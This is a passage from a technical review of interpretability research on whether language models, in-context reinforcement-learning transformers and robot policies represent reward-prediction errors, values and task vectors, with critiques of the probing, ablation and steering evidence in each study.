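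In the original grid, features in several later blocks had correlations of at least 0.75 with the error. Switching off four of them significantly reduced the accuracy of Llama's predictions, while switching off weakly correlated features in the same blocks had very little effect. The high correlations need some caution because, in this task, Demircan and colleagues averaged the error over the agent's whole history, and an agent's errors tend to shrink as it learns. A feature that tracked how far the record had progressed might therefore correlate well with the error. Their comparisons with myopic learning, random rewards and the look-up strategy do not test for this.

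### The same kind of signal without rewards

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a list of 401 words produced by a random walk among 15 nodes, each with a random name. The nodes formed three communities of five, with a few links between communities. Every node had four neighbours, so even a perfect model could predict the next word only 25% of the time, and Llama reached 24.3%.

An agent can learn such a map with temporal difference errors by predicting future visits instead of future rewards. The successor representation M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with later visits discounted. Each move gives one error for every possible s′:

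δ(s′) = [1 if s′ = s, otherwise 0] + γM(next state, s′) − M(s, s′)

The best-matching features correlated at up to 0.62 with the successor representation and 0.60 with its errors. Features matched a simpler learner, which counts how often each node follows another, less closely, with correlations of 0.49 for its transition probabilities and 0.18 for its measure of surprise. When Demircan and colleagues switched off the feature in block 64 that best matched the error, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, and the communities became less distinct in the next block. Random guessing among the 15 nodes would score 6.7%, so the model kept most of what it had learned. Features that matched the error also reappeared soon after block 64.

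The successor representation is a smoothed version of the map, in which nodes a few steps apart have similar representations. Attention could produce something similar by mixing each word's state with those of nearby words, without computing an error. Still, the task shows that a feature can match a temporal difference error without being related to reward. The three tasks also used separate autoencoders, so it is unknown whether Llama uses one error signal for all of them.

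### How these signals differ from a task vector

A task vector for the two-step game would contain the result of learning, such as "pick Left, then Right if you see an apple". The temporal difference error contains only the latest correction, so it changes at every step and, as with the lever machine, does not identify the best action. The Q-values are closer to a task vector because they rank the actions.

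Patching a task vector tests whether it is sufficient to make the model do the task, whereas Demircan and colleagues found their features by correlation and then removed them, which tests whether the model needs them. They did not patch the errors or the values into a run without a history, which would test sufficiency. In such a test, a state taken from a game where the best choices are Left and then Right would have to produce both choices in a new game.

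### Why rewards mattered in these tasks

These results seem to conflict with those of Kwon and colleagues, who found that reversing or removing the rewards hardly changed how much language models improved at programming and at a science game. But the tasks differ in what else the model can learn from. The words "Left" and "Right" give no hint of which choice is better, so Llama has to use the points. In programming, a model can learn from an earlier program even without seeing its score. The two-step game also repeats the same few choices 30 times, whereas most new programs differ from the earlier ones. When Kwon and colleagues showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs for a problem, without rewards, about a third of its new programs matched one of them.

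Model size may also matter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama failed to learn the two-step game, and the open models in the programming experiments had between 4 and 9 billion parameters. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because larger commercial models were also insensitive to the rewards for programs. The grid results agree quite well with the programming results, since Llama could predict many of the moves without reward information.

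The two sets of findings are compatible because a model may use rewards when nothing else in the prompt reveals the better action, and make little use of them otherwise. Testing this would require giving the same model both kinds of task, with true and reversed rewards, and checking whether error features appear in both.

### Estimates of the model's own success

A language model may also represent how likely it is to succeed, even when the prompt contains no rewards. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, defined the value of an unfinished solution as the probability that the model will reach the right answer. They trained small neural networks to predict this value from hidden states, and found that less than 1% of the numbers in a state were enough. They call these numbers value neurons.

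Before the model had written anything, the value neurons could partly distinguish problems it would solve from those it would not. Given one problem of each kind, they ranked the one the model would solve higher 67% of the time, on average across four models and two benchmarks. Ranking by question length alone was right 62% of the time, and was more accurate than the value neurons in the smallest model. Much of this early signal may therefore be a rough estimate of difficulty.

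In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, setting the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing a random 1% had almost no effect. Removing value neurons in one of these layers barely changed accuracy on factual questions, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons are specifically related to reward. But the difference could also arise because damage has many more chances to accumulate over a long solution than over a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and they call the causal evidence preliminary.

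A second set of neurons, named dopamine neurons after the brain cells that signal errors in reward prediction, tracked changes in the estimated chance of success from one paragraph to the next. Their signal seems useful for choosing between candidate paragraphs. When a model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted error (the greatest unexpected improvement), average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. The model never receives the rewards in these experiments, so although the neurons may help it evaluate its own reasoning, they are not evidence that it learns from past rewards.

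### Uncertainty and empowerment in an exploration game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) examined how language models and people choose what to try next in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 attempts, Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25 elements on average, people discovered 42, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177.

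Pan and colleagues measured two reasons for choosing an element. Uncertainty is high for elements the player has rarely used:

U = √( log T / (t + 1) )

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number of times the player has chosen the element. After 100 attempts, an element has an uncertainty of 2.15 if it is unused and 0.96 if the player has chosen it four times. Empowerment is high for elements that should lead to many others. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, for example, and "alien" to only one. People's choices depended on both quantities. Apart from o1, the language models relied mostly on uncertainty.

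Pan and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for representations of uncertainty and empowerment in Llama 3.1 70B. The feature that correlated most strongly with uncertainty (0.73) was in layer 2, and the one that correlated most strongly with empowerment (0.55) was in layer 72 of 80. The feature that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. They suggest that the model settles on a choice before it has processed empowerment.

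The layers where the correlations peak are weak evidence for this conclusion. Uncertainty depends only on how often each element has been used, which early layers could estimate from repeated words, whereas empowerment depends on what the elements mean. If the model tends to choose rarely used elements, any feature that tracks these counts will also predict its choices, even if the model hasn't made a decision by that layer. The layers after 72 can also still change the answer.

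The ablations do not settle the matter. Switching off the empowerment feature made the model's choices depend even less on empowerment, as one would expect if the model used it. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, leaving too few valid ones to test whether it still preferred unfamiliar elements. Pan and colleagues infer that the feature is fundamental to understanding the task, but it might instead help the model to follow the format or keep track of the list of elements. The intervention might also have damaged layer 2 in a way that all the later layers amplified. Switching off an unrelated feature in layer 2 would help to separate these possibilities.

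Weaker interventions are easier to interpret if the model can still do the task. Pan and colleagues tried slightly weakening and slightly strengthening features, but both made the model worse at the game. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports more success with a related kind of exploration, in which a model either stays within a cluster of related items or switches to a new one. Steering along a direction that predicted switches changed how often the model switched, compared with random noise. The size of the effect varied by model and layer, and steering increased switching more reliably than it reduced it.

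### An error signal that a vector contains but does not apply

A vector taken from a model's history might contain an error signal without producing the learning that the error should cause. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found a case of this in grammar, with no rewards involved. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and each verb tends to favour one form. After reading one form, both people and language models become more likely to use it again. The effect is stronger when the form was unexpected for that verb, as it would be if they were learning from an error.

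Zhou and colleagues averaged Llama-2-13B's hidden states after it had read several sentences with the same verb and form, then added the result to the model's state in a new sentence. From about layer 15 of 40, these vectors made the model favour the form it had read. But they did not reproduce the stronger effect of unexpected forms. If, hypothetically, one verb took the "to her" form 20% of the time and another 90%, seeing that form would give errors of −0.8 and −0.1 (the form's probability minus 1), so learning from errors would predict a larger shift after the first verb. The vectors produced a larger shift for verbs like the second.

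Zhou and colleagues nevertheless used regression to find a direction in the vectors that encoded the error. Moving the vectors along this direction changed the model's preferences as error-based learning predicts. They conclude that the vectors contain error signals that the model does not use. This fits the effect of the unedited vectors, but the edits show that later layers can respond to this direction. Much of the signal also reflects which form the model had read, so editing the error partly edits the form.

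Finding an error signal in a vector saved from a reward history would not show that the vector captures the process that makes surprising rewards count for more. The vector might only shift the model's choices by a fixed amount.

### Steering effects that reverse later in a conversation

A direction's effect may also change as the context grows. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that predicted, just before an answer, whether it would be "yes". In an empty prompt, steering along this direction made "yes" more likely. After a scripted conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god, the same steering made "no" more likely for questions about chakras.

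The reversal occurred after only one of the two conversations tested. After the other, which was about whether the model is conscious, steering had much the same effect as in an empty prompt.

Other measurements suggest that such changes depend on the topic and on the role the model is playing. After the chakra conversation, the model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions. A separate direction that distinguished true answers from false ones also reversed for chakra questions. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, this direction switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much weaker effects, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little change in the two main conversations.

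The context also changes as the record of actions and rewards grows, so a vector that works in the third episode might have a different effect in the thirtieth. The error feature in the two-step game gives some reason for optimism, because it continued to follow the error after the rules of the game changed. But the prompt's format never varied, and Demircan and colleagues did not test whether switching the feature off had the same effect early and late in a run.

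### No transplant of a reward history so far

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that extracts a vector from a language model as it processes a history of rewards, then inserts that vector into a run without the history. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

The closest experiment found for this report is by Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*. They collected a language model's successful and failed attempts at tasks such as household chores in a text game, and saved the model's hidden states. For a new task, their system finds the most similar old tasks, builds a vector from the differences between the hidden states of successful and failed attempts, and adds it to the model's state at every token it generates. When a model had only failed at a task, they compared the useful steps within an attempt with steps that were invalid or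 repeated the previous command.

In Qwen3-8B, these vectors raised the average score on four benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3. Written instructions based on past attempts raised it to 37.9, and using both raised it to 41.9. The success rate on the household chores rose from 39.6% to 56.7%, but on a science game Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower with the vectors than without them. Two methods that used one fixed vector for a whole benchmark did worse on average, so building the vector from similar tasks seems to help.

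This shows that activations from past attempts can improve later attempts, but not that a vector can carry what a model has learned from rewards. The saved attempts consist of states and actions, and the experimenters use the outcomes only to sort them. *RoboIRS* (2026) applies a similar method to robots, with vectors that separate successful runs from failed ones. Both methods compare different behaviour, not the same behaviour with different rewards. A vector that discouraged the model from repeating its last command could raise the model's score in a text game without containing any information about which actions were rewarded.

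## Representations inside agents trained to act

Unlike language models, some agents can succeed in training only by using a record of past actions and rewards. That makes them a better place to look for a vector that holds what they learn from that record.

### A navigator that stores results in its record

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to navigate unfamiliar environments. As in Lee and colleagues' work, the model learned to predict the best action in a query state from a record of the task. Each token in the record is a memory of one step, containing the state, action, next state and reward. The query token comes last.

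One family of environments consisted of five-by-five grids, each with a reward on a hidden square. The layout never changed, but each new grid had a new reward location and a new random ten-number code for each square, so the model had to infer from the record where each square was. The other family consisted of branching mazes, and the test maze was a full binary tree with 127 states.

In new grids, the model scored close to the maximum once its record contained a single reward. Two Q-learning agents trained on the same records did much worse, as expected, since they had no experience of similar grids. Even when the record contained only a roundabout route to the reward, the model took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

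The query token's hidden states suggest how the model does this. The states for different squares are jumbled when the record is short but form a map of the grid when it is long. Squares in the same position in different grids also end up with similar states, even though their codes differ. In the mazes, the map is coarser, and states from different mazes match best near the root and at the ends of the branches. Removing the rewards from the record hardly changed the map of the grid, so the model must learn most of this structure from the moves alone.

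Fang and Rajan then tested whether the model uses either of the two standard kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free methods, such as Q-learning, store values and pick the action with the highest one. In the mazes, linear probes could read the value of the current state only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent from further away. In the grids, the probes worked well, but they predicted straight-line distance to the reward better than the true value, which depends on the moves available, so they were probably detecting geometry. These results are evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't store values, since a linear probe can miss them.

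Model-based methods plan a route using knowledge of how actions change the environment. To choose its next move this way, the model would need to use information about the steps between its position and the goal. Fang and Rajan blocked the query's attention to those steps, and the model still chose the correct move.

The model seems to do some of this work earlier, while it processes the record. In the test maze, the best move is back towards the root unless the agent is on the path from the root to the reward. Only six states require a choice between left and right. Fang and Rajan could decode from each memory token whether its step lay on that path. This information appeared first for the steps closest to the goal and those farthest from it, and later for steps at intermediate distances, as if the model were linking neighbouring steps. In the last layer, the query needed to attend only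 to memories of the current state. Restricting attention further to memories on the path did not make the decision worse, but restricting it to memories off the path did.

Fang and Rajan place this strategy outside the standard categories. That seems right for when the agent makes a decision, but linking steps backwards from a goal is close to planning in advance.

### Why this is not a task vector

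In Hendel and colleagues' account, one hidden state contains the whole rule and works for any query. The maze agent instead spreads its results over many memory tokens, and the query attends to the few that concern the agent's current state. The query's hidden state needs to hold only one decision, such as "go left", which would be useless elsewhere in the maze. This is more like the label words that Zheng and colleagues studied, where part of the information is stored at each example's position.

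A single vector is more plausible in the grid, because two coordinates are enough to locate the reward. But an agent with no record of the grid couldn't use them, since it wouldn't know which code belonged to which square. A fair transplant test would give the agent a record of the same grid with the rewards removed, then patch in a hidden state from a run that included the rewards. If one patched state led the agent to the goal from every square, that state would count as a task vector. If the agent needed patches at many memory tokens, what it learned would be distributed across those tokens.

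Fang and Rajan's main experiments show which tokens the model needs in a particular run. They do not show whether those tokens would work in another run, because they do not include a transplant of this kind.

### Built by hand, found by training, or observed

Fang and Rajan inferred an algorithm from a trained model, whereas three theoretical papers start with a known algorithm and examine whether a transformer can carry it out. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers policy evaluation, which means estimating how much reward a fixed policy will earn from each state. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) covers two methods that also improve the policy. SARSA learns the values of the actions the agent takes, and actor-critic adjusts the policy directly using estimated values. *Agentic Transformers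 Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers searching a tree for a hidden goal.

| Paper | Built by hand | Proved about training | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie, Chen and colleagues | Policy evaluation with softmax attention | The hand-built weights minimise a training loss in the limit of long records and many layers | A small trained model developed similar weights |
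| Liang and Lai | SARSA and actor-critic in one block with linear attention | Training to imitate the update succeeds if it starts close enough to a solution | Training from small random weights also succeeded, and the model worked on 100 new tasks |
| Yang, Huang and colleagues | Depth-first search with two attention heads | Training on the final reward alone finds this search in a simplified model, given shallow trees first | Simulations agreed with the proof |

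In the first construction, each layer performs one round of temporal difference learning. If δₖ is the error at step k of the record, the value of a state s changes by

new v(s) = v(s) + Σ K(s, sₖ) δₖ

where K is the attention that s pays to sₖ, the state in which step k began. Suppose there are three steps, with attention weights of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 and errors of 2, 0 and −1. The estimate then rises by 1.9 − 0.02 = 1.88. With 15 layers and one fixed set of weights, the estimates became more accurate as the record grew, averaged over 300 random tasks.

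The proof that these estimates converge requires each state to give more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to records of itself, which is over 95% when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The guarantee therefore hardly applies to models that generalise between similar states. Xie, Chen and colleagues also present their result about the training loss as an explanation of why the weights emerge. But other weights might also minimise the loss, and the proof does not show that training reaches any minimum.

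Liang and Lai give their transformer a record of n steps together with the agent's current parameters w. For SARSA, it returns

new w = w + (α/n) Σ δᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is a list of numbers describing the state and action at step i, and α is the learning rate. A separate program uses the new w to choose actions, collects another record and runs the transformer again.

Here w resembles a task vector. The model computes it from actions and rewards at a single position, and it determines the policy in every state, provided the descriptions φ stay the same. However, the experimenters reserved that position for w and trained the model to reproduce the exact SARSA update, so the result shows that such a vector is possible, but not that an agent would form one without this help. The actor-critic version needed even more help. Its prompt included a precomputed term describing how each action's probability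 depends on the policy's parameters, and when the experimenters supplied the raw descriptions instead, the transformer no longer recovered the exact update. A single head with softmax attention also did not match the SARSA target.

In the search problem, the agent sees only its current node and a label marking it as a dead end, the goal or neither. It can go down one of k branches or back up, and repeating an action at the same node ends the episode. One attention head finds earlier visits to the current node and lowers the scores of the branches already tried. The other favours going up at a dead end and going down elsewhere.

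An example with three branches and invented scores shows how the two heads combine. At an ordinary node, the second head adds 1 to each branch and subtracts 3 from "up". The first head divides a total penalty of 30 among the branches already tried. After one attempt, that branch scores 1 − 30 = −29, the other two score 1 and "up" scores −3, so the agent tries a new branch. After all three, each branch scores 1 − 10 = −9, so "up" has the highest score and the agent moves up.

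Training starts with all weights at zero. On trees of depth one, the agent learns to avoid repeats and to leave dead ends, but it still fails on most deeper trees because it does not go back up from a node whose branches it has exhausted. It learns to do so on trees of depth two. The proof then guarantees a success rate as close to 100% as desired on deeper trees, up to a maximum depth fixed in advance.

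The simplified model's design restricts the first head to retrieving past actions and the second to retrieving labels, so the division of labour between them is less of a discovery than it may seem. Training determines how the model uses each kind of information. Like the maze agent, this agent retrieves information from its record at every step and does not need to compress the record into one vector.

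### When rewards lead an agent to represent a hidden state

These proofs apply to settings the theorists chose because learning is tractable in them. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) examined how often ordinary reinforcement learning leads an agent to represent something it needs but cannot see.

In one of the games, the agent chooses about half the digits in a string of 0s and 1s, and the environment picks the rest at random. The agent earns a reward at the end if the number of 1s is even. It sees every digit, but it has to keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Allchin used many games of this type. Each is a finite automaton, which means it has a fixed set of states and a rule for how each symbol changes the state.

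The agents were small recurrent networks, which update one hidden state as each symbol arrives. When Allchin trained such networks directly to report the automaton's state, they did so perfectly, so a failure after reward training does not come from a lack of capacity. A linear probe measured what the reward-trained agents had learned:

recovery = (probe accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If m is 50% and the probe is right 70% of the time, recovery is 0.4. Allchin counted anything below 0.5 as a failure.

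The training algorithm made a large difference. Agents trained with A2C, a basic algorithm, played the odd-or-even game no better than random, and the probe's accuracy stayed at chance even after five times as much training. PPO, a stronger algorithm, improved both the reward and the probe's accuracy, but that accuracy remained well below what the network could support.

Agents also failed the probe more often when the game was a permutation automaton, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. The odd-or-even game is an example. A 1 swaps the two states and a 0 leaves them alone, so the agent can never safely forget an earlier digit. In a test on new automata, agents failed the probe on 86 of 103 permutation automata and 20 of 50 others. Allchin deliberately included many hard cases, so these are not failure rates for tasks in general.

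Allchin's suggested explanation is that the reward provides too little information about early actions. In the odd-or-even game, a single later random digit makes odd and even equally likely, so an early choice doesn't affect the average reward unless the agent reacts to what follows. An untrained agent can't yet react usefully, so it struggles to learn why the count matters.

Agents rarely earned high rewards without representing the state. Of the 106 cases where they failed to represent it, only two reached at least 85% of the best possible reward. In one game, the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward even though the probe could read the state well. In a similar game, Allchin edited the hidden state along the probe's direction. The action changed as predicted in 4 to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4 to 7% for random directions. Some agents therefore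 seem to use the decoded state, while others may not.

Each agent was trained on one automaton, so its hidden state tracks progress within a known task and does not identify the task, as a task vector would. Editing a direction within a run also differs from moving what an agent has learned into a run with no history.

Allchin also tried the method on Qwen2.5 language models, in what the paper calls a preliminary feasibility check. The prompt presented each step as a tool call with arbitrary symbols, and the model had to choose without writing out its reasoning. A probe on the 3-billion-parameter model, which had not yet been trained on the game, read the state of a five-state counter with 61% accuracy after eight steps, but its accuracy was close to chance (20%) after 24 steps. Models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that were fine-tuned to report the state showed a similar decline in accuracy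 with more steps on counters with three or more states, and the larger models did no better at 24 steps.

Reinforcement learning then gave unstable results. On a seven-state counter with eight steps, five of six runs of the 3-billion-parameter model came close to the optimal reward, but none stayed there, and four collapsed to below random play. In two collapsed runs that Allchin examined, the best probes still recovered the state with 80% and 90% accuracy, but the best probe on the original model had already reached 87%. Unlike the small networks, the language model began with much of the representation, so a successful probe after training does not show that the rewards created that representation.

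### Steering robots towards success

Vision-language-action policies take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In many of them, a model pretrained on images and text passes its results to a second network, the action expert, which produces the movements.

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steered several robot policies with activations from earlier runs. For each task, they recorded 15 runs, sorted them into successes and failures, and built a filter from each group. If activations vary by an amount λ along some direction, the filter keeps a fraction

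c = λ / (λ + α⁻²)

of that direction, where α controls how selective the filter is. With α = 1, a variance of 9 gives 0.9 and a variance of 0.25 gives 0.2. They then combined the two filters with a soft version of "success and not failure". A direction with c = 0.9 in successes and 0.2 in failures keeps about 0.73 of its size, whereas one with 0.9 in both keeps only about 0.10. The steered state is a weighted average of the original state and the filtered one.

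The table compares one such filter, applied throughout each run, with two other steering methods. LIBERO-10 has ten long kitchen tasks, and the RoboCasa test has seven shorter tasks in kitchens that change between runs.

| Policy and benchmark | No steering | One added vector | Sparse autoencoder features | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
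| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 42% | 45% |

π0.5 reached 80% on LIBERO-10 with a separate filter for each stage of producing a movement. Steering raised its success rate by about 40 percentage points on average across three real-robot tasks, with 15 trials per task.

Fully trained policies rarely fail on LIBERO-10, so Miao and colleagues used an early training checkpoint to get enough failures. Steering's gain there may partly come from making up for unfinished training. More generally, the filter works only by shrinking nearly every direction in the hidden state, sparing a few that make up about 1% of the dimensions. The main comparison does not include a filter that spares the same number of random directions, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from sparing the right directions and how much from shrinking the rest.

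Miao and colleagues also report that a filter from one task can help with another, but some of their figures cannot be right as stated. One is a gain of 80 percentage points on a task where the unsteered policy already succeeded 60% of the time.

Interventions can also damage a robot policy in ways that standard checks miss. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced hidden states at layer 16 of the OpenVLA policy with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The reconstructions captured 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA divides each action into seven tokens, each with 256 possible values, so a small error can change a movement, and the mistakes build up over a run. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, still succeeded in over 95% of runs with reconstructions at any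 layer tested.

To avoid this damage, Jin and colleagues changed selected features and added only the resulting difference to the original state:

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

Here z is the autoencoder's list of feature strengths, z′ is the edited list, and D turns a list back into a hidden state. Demircan and colleagues replaced the whole state instead in their Llama ablations.

Jin and colleagues looked for features whose activity changed at recurring events in the robot's motion. Editing single features of this kind measurably reduced OpenVLA's success rate. In π0.5, editing single features in the vision-language part had almost no effect, but editing features in the action expert caused failure under nearly every method of choosing them by their activity. If features chosen for different reasons all cause failure, the failure is poor evidence of what any one of them represents.

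Jin and colleagues describe other robot studies that intervene on representations of the written instruction or find directions by comparing inputs that call for different actions. None of this work shows learning from rewards in context, because the robot policies receive images and instructions but no record of past rewards. Miao and colleagues use the outcomes only to sort the runs before building the filter.
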